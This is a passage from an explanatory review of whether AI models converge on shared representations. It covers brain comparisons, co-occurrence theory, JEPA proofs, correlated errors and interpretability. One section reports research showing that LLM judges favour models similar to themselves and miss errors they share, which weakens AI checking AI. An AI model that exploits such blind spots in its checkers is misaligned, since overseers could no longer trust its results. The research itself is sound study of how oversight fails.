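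The review concludes that the evidence supports the platonic hypothesis, but its findings on scale are mixed. Antonello and colleagues found that larger models predicted brain activity better, and two later studies found the same. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed once they accounted for the length of the vectors. A longer vector gives the linear map more numbers to predict from, whatever the model has learned. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, an amount a child might encounter, was about as similar to the brain as models trained on billions.

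The last result is evidence against the idea that models need web-scale data to become similar to brains. It also fits poorly with the platonic account, under which a model trained on many more words should learn more about the world and so become more similar to brains. This model's successors were trained on many more words but gained almost no similarity. A defender of the account could reply that fMRI is too coarse to detect the improvement.

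Language models and brains are also not independent, because the models learned from text that people's brains produced. A model that predicts this text well has to learn which things people group together and which distinctions they make, and some of what it learns should resemble the representations in other people's brains. The test materials add to the connection because they too were made by people for other people. They include podcast stories, films, *The Little Prince* and passages from Harry Potter.

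### Where vision networks and brains differ

Vision provides a somewhat more independent comparison, because neuroscientists can record from individual neurons in animals that have never read or written anything. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (2026), Mineault accepts that capable networks and brains should resemble each other by default, but lists four gaps between them. The first, which he calls the predictive gap, is that networks explain only about half of the variation in neural responses in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. This figure has hardly changed in ten years.

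Better networks have not closed the gap between vision models and brains. Mineault reports that Linsley, Feng and Serre found that networks with a classification accuracy above about 70 per cent explained less of the neurons' activity than somewhat less accurate ones did. Gokce and Schrimpf found that with more training data, networks' behaviour kept becoming more like people's, but their similarity to neurons levelled off. The platonic hypothesis predicts that similarity should keep rising, at least until it reaches a limit set by the information the two systems share. Mineault concludes that vision models and brains "are not on a path to convergence".

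His "geometry gap" concerns the direction of prediction. Muzellec and Kar found it harder to predict a network's units from neurons than the reverse. They infer that the network represents features that the brain does not. The difference could partly reflect the small sample of neurons recorded, but it was smaller for networks trained to resist adversarial images. This suggests that some of the extra features are fragile patterns that help a network classify photographs and that brains ignore.

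Chen and Bonner found that networks and brains share a small set of universal dimensions, which seems to conflict with the finding above. Mineault suggests that both findings can be right because the method used to find those dimensions gives most weight to the largest differences between images. Networks and brains may share the dimensions that capture these differences, while networks still have many smaller dimensions of their own.

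### What similarity to a brain can rule out

Even partial similarity between a network and a brain is strong evidence that neither document overlap nor inheritance is necessary for similar representations. A monkey whose neurons resemble a network's units has not seen the network's training photographs, and it did not learn from an earlier model.

The similarity between networks and brains is weaker evidence against shared selection as an explanation. People photograph things that interest them, often from eye level and with the subject in the middle, so a network trained on their photographs receives something like human visual experience. Raugel and colleagues gave much the same explanation for how training images affect a network's similarity to the brain.

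People also choose the test images, and their choice can make two systems look similar whatever the systems learned from. Suppose a researcher shows 50 faces and 50 buildings to a brain and a network. Both keep faces far from buildings, but they arrange the images within each group in unrelated ways. Their CKA would be close to 1 because the gap between the groups is much larger than the differences within them. With only the faces, the score would be near chance. A high score on familiar, clearly separated objects may therefore show only that both systems make the distinctions the researcher chose to test.

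## Whether learning the statistics of data amounts to learning the world

The comparisons across languages, molecules and galaxies show that networks can learn similar representations without training on the same documents. They might do so because they have learned what the world is like, or because they have learned how people record it. Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the first explanation. Most of the argument concerns the statistics of data, and it applies to the world only under two further assumptions.

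### From co-occurrence to similarity

The simplified world in this argument is a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event z into an image x, and a writer turns the same event into a text y. Two events co-occur if they happen within a fixed window of time. P(a, b) is the probability that a randomly drawn co-occurring pair is (a, b), and P(a) is the overall probability of a.

The network is a contrastive learner, meaning it learns to tell observations that co-occurred (positive pairs) from observations drawn independently (negative pairs). It scores each pair by the dot product of the two observations' vectors, f(a)·f(b). A fraction r of the pairs are positive.

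1. The pair (a, b) turns up as a positive with probability r·P(a, b), and as a negative with probability (1 − r)·P(a)·P(b).
2. The best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is positive: log [ r·P(a, b) / ((1 − r)·P(a)·P(b)) ].
3. This splits into log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b)) ] and log [ r / (1 − r) ].
4. The first part is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. The second part is the same for every pair, so call it c. The trained network therefore satisfies f(a)·f(b) = PMI(a, b) + c.
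5. If each event produces exactly one image and each image comes from exactly one event, two images co-occur exactly as often as their events do. The same holds for texts, so

f_X(x_a)·f_X(x_b) − c_X = PMI(z_a, z_b) = f_Y(y_a)·f_Y(y_b) − c_Y

The constants cancel when dot products are converted into distances, so a vision network and a language network would have identical distances between all events. A rotation could then turn one representation into the other. Another common objective, in which the network picks the true partner out of several candidates, leads to the same result apart from a change of scale.

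Dot products cannot reproduce every table of numbers, so a network with exactly these scores may not exist. Huh and colleagues prove that one exists under a condition they call "somewhat strict". Different events must never co-occur more often than chance, and their PMI values must all lie in a band of small width δ. With N events, each event's rate of co-occurrence with itself, relative to chance, must also be at least e^(Nδ) times that of the least related pair. For 1,000 events and a band of width 0.01, that factor is about 22,000. They expect that others can relax the condition, since networks could converge without representing PMI exactly.

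### Where the world enters the argument

The first four steps show that a contrastive learner recovers the statistics of its data, whatever produced that data, so they would work equally well for a collection of fairy tales. The argument doesn't involve the world until the fifth step.

One explicit assumption there is that observations and events correspond one to one. This often fails for captions, because the same few words fit many scenes. Suppose that red balls occur with grass twice as often as chance and blue balls half as often, which gives PMI values of +0.69 and −0.69. If both kinds are equally common and every caption just mentions "a ball", the text preserves only the average ratio, 1.25, so a positive and a negative association become one weak positive association with a PMI of ln 1.25, or 0.22. Huh and colleagues expect similarity to stop at a ceiling because of such losses.

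The other assumption, which is easier to miss, is that events appear in the dataset as often as they occur. This holds in the simplified world because the camera and the writer both record every event, in order. Real photographers and writers choose what to record, and a historian can mention Caesar and Napoleon in the same sentence though they lived centuries apart.

Huh and colleagues allow the argument to be made without assuming a state of the world behind the observations. This makes it harder to refute, but it is then no longer about the world. Images and texts would lead to the same representation if their statistics matched, but we would still need to explain why they match.

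### When writers mention black sheep

In an invented example where the sampling assumption fails, 10 per cent of sheep and 30 per cent of all objects in a collection of photographs are black. The pointwise mutual information of "sheep" and "black" is ln(0.1/0.3), or about −1.10, so a vision network should represent the two as less related than they would be by chance.

Writers mention colour mainly when it is unusual. "Black" makes up 60 per cent of the colour words they use for sheep, against 30 per cent of colour words overall. The PMI is now ln(0.6/0.3), or about +0.69, and a language network should represent "black" and "sheep" as more related than chance. Writers can produce these figures without saying anything false. Out of 1,000 sheep, they might mention the colour of 27 of the 100 black ones and 18 of the 900 others.

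The size of the distortion follows from the writers' habits. Let s(a, b) be the chance that a combination of a and b gets recorded when it occurs, s(a) and s(b) the average chance for combinations that include a or b, and s̄ the average for all combinations. Then

PMI in the data = PMI in the world + ln [ s(a, b)·s̄ / (s(a)·s(b)) ]

For black sheep, s(a, b) is 0.27, while the average for all sheep is 45 in 1,000, or 0.045. People mention black things in general as often as other things, so s(b) and s̄ cancel. The extra term is therefore ln(0.27/0.045) = ln 6, or 1.79. If the photographs match the world, this equals the gap between −1.10 and +0.69.

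A second group of writers with the same habits would produce the same extra term. As in the banana example, language networks trained on the two collections would learn similar representations even if the collections had no pages in common, but those representations would differ from the vision network's.

Comparing text with images can therefore reveal a habit that only writers have, because it lowers the similarity between language and vision networks. A habit that writers share with photographers raises the similarity instead. If photographers also sought out black sheep, the extra term would appear in both kinds of data, and both networks would learn a relation that does not hold among real sheep.

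### Colours and longer captions

Huh and colleagues used colours to test on real data whether image and text statistics lead to the same representation. For images, they took 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10 photographs, each pair at most four pixels apart, and calculated the PMI of each pair of colours. For text, they put 20 colour words into short neutral sentences and took the vectors from two versions of the language model RoBERTa, one trained contrastively and the other to predict missing words. They then placed the colours in three dimensions so that similar ones were close together.

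The colour layouts from images and from text roughly matched, and both resembled CIELAB, a colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different to people. Abdou and colleagues had reported the resemblance for text in 2021 and found that it grew with model size.

This is real agreement between sources that share no documents, and physics plausibly explains the image half, since neighbouring pixels usually show the same surface under slightly different light. But Huh and colleagues present the match only as pictures, without a similarity score, after rotating, shifting, scaling and flipping each layout to fit CIELAB as closely as possible. More importantly, they avoided sentences that named objects, because an object's name might carry a bias towards one colour. That was sensible for studying colour words, but it excluded the cases where selection matters most.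 Frequent mentions of black sheep could distort what a model learns about the colour of sheep, but they wouldn't change orange's place between red and yellow. The study supports the view that text preserves the relations among colours, but leaves open whether it preserves the colours of things.

Their other test varied caption length. They took images with very detailed descriptions, had Llama 3 summarise each description at several lengths, and measured the similarity between language and vision models at each length. Longer captions gave higher similarity. Huh and colleagues suggest that detail brings captions closer to a one-to-one record of the image, much as adding "red" or "blue" would separate the two kinds of ball.

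The result is weak evidence about what the models learned from, because only the test captions changed, not the training data. A supporter of the shared-selection explanation would expect the same rise, since captions requested as full descriptions include obvious details that people usually leave out.

### A theorem about paired observations

In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, claimed to have turned the hypothesis into a theorem. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns from positive pairs, which here are any two inputs that its developers treat as views of the same thing. Training brings the vectors of the two inputs together, while a constraint prevents the network from giving every input the same vector:

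minimise E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖², subject to E[f] = 0 and E[f fᵀ] = I

The constraint makes each coordinate average zero, gives it a variance of 1 and keeps it uncorrelated with the others. The theorem states that JEPAs trained separately on images, text or any other modality learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, under these conditions:

1. The world has a finite number of states, and no two states produce the same image or the same text.
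2. Each state is equally common in every modality.
3. The positive pairs link the same states, equally often, in every modality.
4. Every network finds the best solution for unlimited data, and that solution is unique apart from rotations.

The proof assumes that no two states produce the same image or the same text, so each image or text identifies one state. Switching from images to texts then only relabels the inputs, which does not change the objective, so all the networks solve the same problem. If that problem has only one solution, they all learn it.

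The first two conditions restate the assumptions of Huh and colleagues in a slightly different form. Captions still describe only part of a scene, and writers still over-report black sheep. The third condition makes explicit that somebody has to decide what counts as a pair. In the earlier argument, a pair was two events that occurred close together in time.

Balestriero and LeCun also bound how far apart two representations can be when the pairs differ between modalities. Let K₁ and K₂ be tables of how often each modality's pairs link any two states, adjusted for how common those states are. Let δ be the difference in how strongly the pairs support the last direction the network has room for and the next one. Once one representation is rotated to match the other as closely as possible, the root-mean-square distance between them is at most (2√2/δ)·‖K₁ − K₂‖. In 300 small artificial worlds,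 the distance was at most 18 per cent of this bound.

### How the pairs decide what a network learns

Consider a world with four equally common scenes: a cat indoors, a cat outdoors, a dog indoors and a dog outdoors. The network represents each scene as +1 or −1, and could use that number to mark either the animal or the place. Both satisfy the constraint, so the objective depends entirely on the pairs.

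| What the developers pair | Loss if the number marks the animal | Loss if the number marks the place |
|---|---|---|
| Two views of the same scene | 0 | 0 |
| Views of any scenes in the same place | 2 | 0 |
| Views of any scenes with the same animal | 0 | 2 |

The four scenes differ in both place and animal, and the pairing determines which difference a network learns. If developers pair both images and texts by place, both networks learn to distinguish places, and their representations converge. If they pair images by place but texts by animal, the two representations are uncorrelated, even though the networks have seen the same four scenes equally often.

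The first row is a problem for Balestriero and LeCun's summary of their result, which describes good pairs as two observations of one scene. Taken literally, such pairs never link different scenes, so they provide no reason to prefer one distinction between scenes to another. Xin Li (2026) proves this in general in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*. With 60 states and vectors of eight numbers, the equally good solutions form a space of 436 dimensions, and rotations of any one solution account for only 28 of them, so two networks could both solve the problem perfectly and have nothing in common.

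This objection does not apply to the formal theorem, which also allows pairs that link different but related states. With such pairs, the theorem holds only if they determine a single best solution, and nobody has shown that real captions and photographs do. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. Li's proof does not mean that trained networks will diverge, because real networks treat similar inputs alike, which connects scenes that the pairs leave separate.

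Under the theorem, convergence therefore depends on how the data are paired. Two cameras that record the same street at the same moments would pair states that occur together in the world, and networks trained on their recordings could converge on something real. When people choose the pairs, the networks may converge on what those people consider related.

### Two captions of one scene, or two parts of one document

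Every caption has features that come from its writer rather than the scene, such as its wording. Two people's captions of the same photograph share the scene but usually not the wording, while two altered copies of a single caption share both. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, in their idealised setting, a network trained on separately written captions does not record the wording. A network trained on altered copies may use some of its capacity to record it, and no rotation can match that part of the representation to an image.

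They argue that next-token prediction has the same weakness. A language model learns to connect the beginning of a document with its continuation, which has the same author and style. Its training loss can be written similarly to a JEPA's, with one part that rewards a match and another that prevents collapse. The proof about wording does not cover next-token prediction, which makes the argument partly heuristic, so they tested the claim.

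They trained text networks of the same design on the same texts and changed only the objective and the pairs. The texts were captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs in the first test and text accompanying 940 million web images in the second. The table gives each network's nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) with DINOv2.

| How the text network learned | Flickr captions, tested on Flickr | Web image texts, tested on Wikipedia captions |
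|---|---|---|
| Matching different texts about one image | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Matching altered copies of one text | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Predicting the next token | 0.122 | 0.111 |

The score of 0.184, an average over three training runs, exceeds the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times larger. A fourth run with a different setting reached only 0.121. Scores within each column differ by up to a factor of two, even though the training documents are identical. Training documents alone evidently do not determine how closely a language network will resemble a vision network.

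The most striking claim is that matching texts about the same image takes far fewer training samples than next-token prediction. A matching network scored 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while a next-token network scored 0.111 after 900 million, about 42 times as many. The real saving may be smaller, because Balestriero and LeCun did not score the next-token network earlier in training, and it may have reached 0.109 sooner. Each matching sample also contained three texts, so the saving is 14-fold when measured in tokens, and the two runs used different training settings. Li considers the comparison too limited to use as quantitative support. In a smaller comparison with 21.6 million samples for each method, matching scored 0.108 and next-token prediction scored 0.071, which supports the claim that matching is more efficient but not the factor of 42.

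Some of the advantage came indirectly from images. For each web image, two of the three texts were written by a captioning model that uses CLIP, a network trained on images and text together, to process images. Replacing those captions with a paraphrase written without access to the image lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.060. The text network processed no images itself, but it learned from descriptions by a model that had, so it inherited more from an earlier model than it would have from ordinary web text.

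Using separate captions also doesn't remove the habits that all writers share. The proof assumes that what each caption adds to the scene or leaves out is independent of what other captions add or leave out. Individual wording roughly fits that assumption, but reporting bias doesn't, because two people who describe the same flock will both mention the black sheep and neither will mention the colour of the white ones. A network trained to keep what the two captions have in common will also keep that bias.

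An experiment with video gives further reason to think that the similarity between networks depends on how their training data was paired. Balestriero and LeCun trained one image network on pairs of frames from the same clip and another on pairs of crops from a single frame. A text network trained on different captions of the same clip agreed more with the frame network than with the crop network (0.067 against 0.059). DINOv2, which also learned from crops, agreed more with the crop network (0.144 against 0.132). If one of the two image networks had just learned more about the world, we would expect it to agree more with both the text network and DINOv2.

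### When a common representation is identifiable

A representation is identifiable if the data and the training method determine it, apart from changes that make no difference, such as a rotation. Huh and colleagues claim that networks with different objectives converge, but the equality they derive holds for learners with the same kind of objective. In their general theory of representation hypotheses, Shi and colleagues work out what happens when the objectives differ.

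They analyse two contrastive learners that receive unlimited data from the same simplified world. One picks the true partner out of several candidates, and the other minimises a different standard loss, called spectral. If the true squared distance between two items is D, the first learner recovers D, but the second arrives at

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a number that sets how strongly similarity affects which items appear together. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become about 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same, so both learners have the same nearest neighbours. The proportions differ, since the largest value is now 2.2 times the smallest instead of four times. More data will not remove the difference. Vision and language models agree better on neighbours than on distances, and this result shows that such a pattern can arise even when two networks have learned exactly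 the same relation.

Data and objective together may not determine the representation. Shi and colleagues show this with a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Stretching the code does not change the output if the second half of the network undoes the stretch. In idealised training with infinitely small steps, the random starting values determine the amount of stretch, however much data the network receives. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, removes this freedom, as does making the two halves share parameters. The main predictions held in these simplified models, but several failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

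Different networks also learn from slightly different data, so a useful theory has to allow for small differences. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies this for transducers, abstract machines that receive actions, change their hidden state and produce observations. One such machine alternates between outputting 0 and 1 while the action is "continue", and pauses on "stay". It needs only two states, but a four-state machine can behave identically, and merging its duplicate states produces the two-state machine. If every machine with a given behaviour could be reduced to the same smallest machine, that machine would be a natural candidate for a common representation.

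This fails in general because some simple behaviours have several implementations that cannot be reduced to a common one, even approximately. It works for linear machines, whose states are vectors that each step transforms linearly, if finitely many dimensions are enough. When two behaviours are sufficiently close, their smallest linear machines nearly match, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Cifuentes proves a similar result, under some further conditions, for machines in which the last state, action and observation determine the next state. Experiments have found signs of these machines inside trained networks, but none has yet found linear ones.

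These results support convergence among networks that model nearly the same observations, which is a narrower claim than convergence on the world. They also apply only when the observations differ slightly, whereas the photographs and texts in the sheep example differ by a factor of six in how strongly they associate sheep with black.

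## What each explanation implies

More varied training data could make models less alike or more alike, depending on which explanation is right. If shared documents are the main cause, two developers could make their models differ just by training on separate web pages. If shared selection is the main cause, they would need text from other communities, or data that people had little part in choosing. If the structure of the world is the main cause, more varied data should make capable models more alike.

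On this last view, as Huh and colleagues point out, images should help to train a language model and sentences should help to train a vision model, with some number of pixels being as useful as a given number of words. They cite an OpenAI report that training on images improved performance on text. Shared selection would also predict some benefit from training on both.

### Similar answers from different chatbots

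Public concern about convergence is mostly about what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into vectors with an OpenAI embedding model and compared them by cosine similarity. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, scored 0.81. The score measures how closely the vectors align, not the share of words or ideas in common, although it is often written as 81 per cent. Some answers did share whole phrases. When asked to describe a phone case, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

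Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and plotted the answers in two dimensions. The answers formed two main groups, a larger one that compared time to a river and a smaller one that compared it to a weaver. The researchers say the causes of the similarity "remain unclear" because developers keep their training details private. They suggest shared data pipelines or contamination by model-generated text as possible causes. According to The Decoder's *Study warns AI could homogenize human creativity*, they also suggested that developers may use overlapping methods to train models to behave as intended.

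*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-analyses these results and disputes how much they show. Among 2,150 answers that the original team shared from 43 models, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river, only 3.3 per cent compared it to weaving, and the rest were spread over many less common metaphors. The models heavily favoured one idea, but there was no second main idea.

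Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher than that, because they share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request with different ideas typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, so a score of 0.81 is much less remarkable than it looks next to 0.11. Some convergence remained, since pairs of answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Neither team has a usable sample of human answers for comparison, and human writers might also favour comparing time to a river, as people have done since Heraclitus.

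The structure of the world can't explain much of this agreement, because a request for a metaphor has no correct answer. Habits in the training text are a more natural explanation, and so is the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. More varied text might therefore produce more varied metaphors even if the platonic representation hypothesis is right. Rewording the request also increases variety somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet who avoids clichés, the answers spread over many more dimensions, and the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

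### Why similar answers do not establish similar representations

*Artificial Hivemind* got its vectors by running the 25 models' answers through one separate model. The vectors don't measure those models' internal activity, and a network's answers are a poor guide to its representations.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows mathematically that networks with two linear layers can give the same answers while representing their inputs differently. Suppose two networks each add a pair of numbers. Network A stores the pair unchanged and then adds. Network B multiplies the second number by 10 when storing it and divides it by 10 before adding. Their answers are always the same, but in network A, (0, 0) is closer to (0, 1) than to (3, 0), while in network B it is closer to (3, 0), because (0, 1) is stored as (0, 10). Networks can also share a representation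 and give different answers, as would happen if a third network stored the pair as A does but then subtracted.

Braun and colleagues also found that networks have much less freedom in how they represent inputs if they must keep working when their parameters are slightly wrong. For the input (0, 1), an error of 0.01 in the last weight changes network A's answer by 0.01 and network B's by 0.1, so a need for robustness favours A. Networks might therefore learn similar representations partly because some representations tolerate parameter errors better than others, whatever the training data.

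According to *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025), two models can also come arbitrarily close to the best possible fit to their data and still have dissimilar representations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a guarantee in the other direction, that two representations can support the same tasks if they preserve the same usable information about the input. This is compatible with the subtracting network because the guarantee concerns what a later layer could compute from the representation, and two networks may still compute different things.

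### Do models fail together?

Similar answers matter more when they are wrong. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, asked whether systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. They compared the observed rate of such repeated failure with the rate expected if the systems failed independently:

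homogenization = share of people whom every system fails / product of the systems' failure rates

For example, if three lenders each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of applicants and their errors are independent, 0.1 per cent of applicants should be wrongly refused by all three. If the actual figure is 1 per cent, the score is 1 / 0.1 = 10.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to predict people's employment, income and health insurance from United States census records. The models learned either from the same people's records or from separate samples of the same size. Sharing records generally increased repeated failure across this and other datasets, though not always. The difference shrank as the samples grew, because two large samples from one source have nearly the same statistics. The models were small and the data were tables, so the result may not carry over to language models.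 But like the Duke experiments, it suggests that training models on separate documents from one source does little to make them independent.

Failures were more concentrated on particular individuals than on racial groups, so an audit that compared only groups could miss people whom every system fails. The results for shared models were mixed. Classifiers trained only on a collection of celebrity photographs failed together more than classifiers built on CLIP, which was trained on far more varied images. The researchers suspect that CLIP's broader training kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity collection. If so, varied data can reduce shared failures even when the systems use the same model.

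*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time on average, while random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and questions that mostly had more options, models agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

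Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more popular than others. Suppose the three wrong options account for 75, 15 and 10 per cent of mistakes. Two models that erred independently at those rates would choose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The most popular one may reflect a misconception in web text, or simply the wording of the question. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows how much the measured correlation depends on the baseline and the choice of models. When only OpenAI's models were compared with one another, their errors did not appear correlated, because under the statistical baseline their agreement counted as evidence that the questions were hard. The correlation became visible when more diverse models were added.

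Shared errors rise with accuracy, which is hard to explain on a simple version of the platonic view, where better models agree because they are right. The shared-data explanation accounts for it easily, because better models fit human text more closely, including its misconceptions. But the evidence isn't decisive, because if a test's answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer and be scored as sharing a mistake.

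Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. This excess shows that using different models doesn't give applicants independent chances. It doesn't measure unfair rejection, because all the firms described the job identically and some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for it.

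### Using one model to check another

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers or to supervise its training. This works badly if the two make the same mistakes, because the checker will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the problem with a score that corrects for accuracy:

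similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree. If each is right 90 per cent of the time, they would agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so 81 per cent agreement is not evidence that two models are similar. The score uses the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers and counts different wrong answers as disagreement.

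The researchers had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51 per cent against 41). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, after the researchers accounted for the judged models' accuracy. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

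Asking several models and taking a vote has the same weakness. If k forecasters' errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is worth only this many independent forecasters:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three chatbots. By this formula, consulting all three is like consulting 1.2 independent ones (the paper gives 1.3). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. Weaker models outvoting the best one may explain part of the gap, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about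 14 per cent of them.

If shared documents are responsible, a checker trained on a separate corpus would help. If shared selection is responsible, a separate corpus of ordinary web text would contain the same omissions and misconceptions, so a better check would come from outside such text, such as running a program or measuring something. Under the world-structure explanation, two good models should agree mainly where they are right, and their remaining errors should fall as their data improve. Choosing a model from a different company is a weak safeguard under any of these explanations. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends testing the models' behaviour directly.

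### Carrying findings from one model's internals to another's

To learn what each part of a network does, interpretability researchers look for units that respond to a particular thing, directions in a layer's vectors that stand for a concept, and circuits (connected parts that together carry out a step of a computation). If all networks represented things alike, researchers could study one model closely and apply the findings to the rest. If the similarity comes from shared documents, findings would carry over only between models that learned from overlapping corpora. If it comes from shared selection, they should carry over to most models that learned from human records. If it comes from world structure, they should also carry over to models trained on other rich data.

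A high similarity score does not guarantee that a unit found in one network also exists in the other. Suppose network A has one unit for dogs and one for cats, so that a dog is (1, 0) and a cat is (0, 1). Network B has the same two points rotated by 45 degrees, with the dog at (0.71, 0.71) and the cat at (−0.71, 0.71). The distance between the points is the same in both networks, and any score that ignores rotation treats the networks as a perfect match. But B's second unit responds equally to dogs and cats, so a researcher who had found the cat unit in A would not find one in B.

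*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism of comparisons between models and brains. It argues that the standard scores miss the internal organisation that circuit analysis tries to reveal, and recommends also comparing how units group by what they respond to. Directions should carry over between models more easily than units, because a researcher can fit a rotation that maps one model's directions onto the other's. Facts have been transferred between language models by rotation, which suggests that this can work. A circuit is harder to translate because it depends on how one layer's activity produces the next layer's, and a match at one layer doesn't show that this process is the same in both models.

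### Will future systems use concepts that people recognise?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers a reason why very different minds might share concepts. It holds that most physical systems have short summaries containing everything about them that matters for predicting distant parts of the world, that people's everyday concepts are mostly such summaries, and that a wide range of learners will arrive at roughly the same ones. For example, the molecules in a box of gas collide so chaotically that their exact positions soon become useless for prediction. Only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful, so a machine or an alien would have to track the same quantities. *Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of Wentworth's research, separates this claim about learners from his proposal for defining abstractions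 mathematically.

*Natural Latents* (2025) develops that mathematics. A latent is a variable that a learner infers rather than observes, and a natural latent meets two conditions, at least approximately. Once the learner knows its value, separate parts of the data give no further information about one another, and each part alone is enough to infer the value. A coin's bias is an example. In 1,000 tosses, either half reveals the bias to within a few percentage points, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one half from the other. The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one learner can translate the variable into another learner's model of the same observations.

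This would considerably strengthen the world-structure explanation by giving a reason why learners with different designs should find the same concepts. It would also make AI systems easier to understand and direct, since a developer who wanted a system to protect trees could expect it to have a concept of trees.

But the guarantee covers learners that model the same observations, and those observations may be human records. The writers in the earlier example mention black sheep more often than white ones. A learner can find out how often they do so from any large batch of their captions, and once it knows the rate, one batch gives it no further information about another. The habit therefore satisfies both conditions. Language models could all learn it and translate it perfectly, even though it comes from the writers and misrepresents how common black sheep are.

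If today's models have recognisable concepts because people chose what to photograph and write about, future systems may not have them. A system that learned mostly from instruments, simulations or its own experiments would lack that human influence. There is already some reason for caution. MACE-OFF, for example, is a model of molecules that performed well with a representation unlike those of other good molecular models.

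If the structure of the world explains the similarity, networks are more likely to learn concepts that people recognise, but this is not guaranteed. A very capable system might use natural concepts that nobody has thought of yet, just as zero was natural but unfamiliar in cultures that had no symbol for it. Some human concepts may also not be natural in Wentworth's sense. A system could share our concept of temperature, which depends mainly on physics, but not our concept of justice, which may depend on human instincts and history.

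### Does convergence imply accuracy?

Models that agree may all be wrong. Training on more data tends to cancel out errors that differ from page to page, but not errors that most pages share. If a thousand websites copy the same false claim, models trained on any large part of the web will probably learn it. The forecasting errors of the three chatbots in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* were highly correlated, yet the best model was less accurate than a community of human forecasters, with a Brier score of 0.161 against their 0.084. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

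Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models may hallucinate less, meaning they output fewer false statements. They reason that if models are converging on an accurate model of reality, and scale drives the convergence, then scale should also reduce hallucination. They make this conditional on future training data being a "sufficiently lossless and diverse set of measurements". The argument depends mostly on that condition. Web text is diverse but far from lossless, as reporting bias shows. Scale also can't supply facts that the data leave out. A model may represent villages and dates very well in general and still guess wrong when asked what year a particular village was founded.

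Their claim about bias is more modest. They accept that large models can exaggerate biases in their training data, but expect larger models to exaggerate less and to reflect the data's biases more accurately. In the sheep example, 10 per cent of the sheep are black, but "black" makes up 60 per cent of the colour words that writers use for sheep. If a small model exaggerated this to 80 per cent, a better one might reach 60, which would remove the exaggeration but still be 50 percentage points above the true share.

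This prediction does not separate the explanations, because a model that fits its data more closely will reproduce the data's biases more faithfully whether the data reflect the world or people's habits. Scale makes a model more accurate about the world only to the extent that its data are accurate. If shared selection is the main cause of convergence, people could mistake growing agreement between models for independent confirmation.

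### What to expect from synthetic data and reinforcement learning

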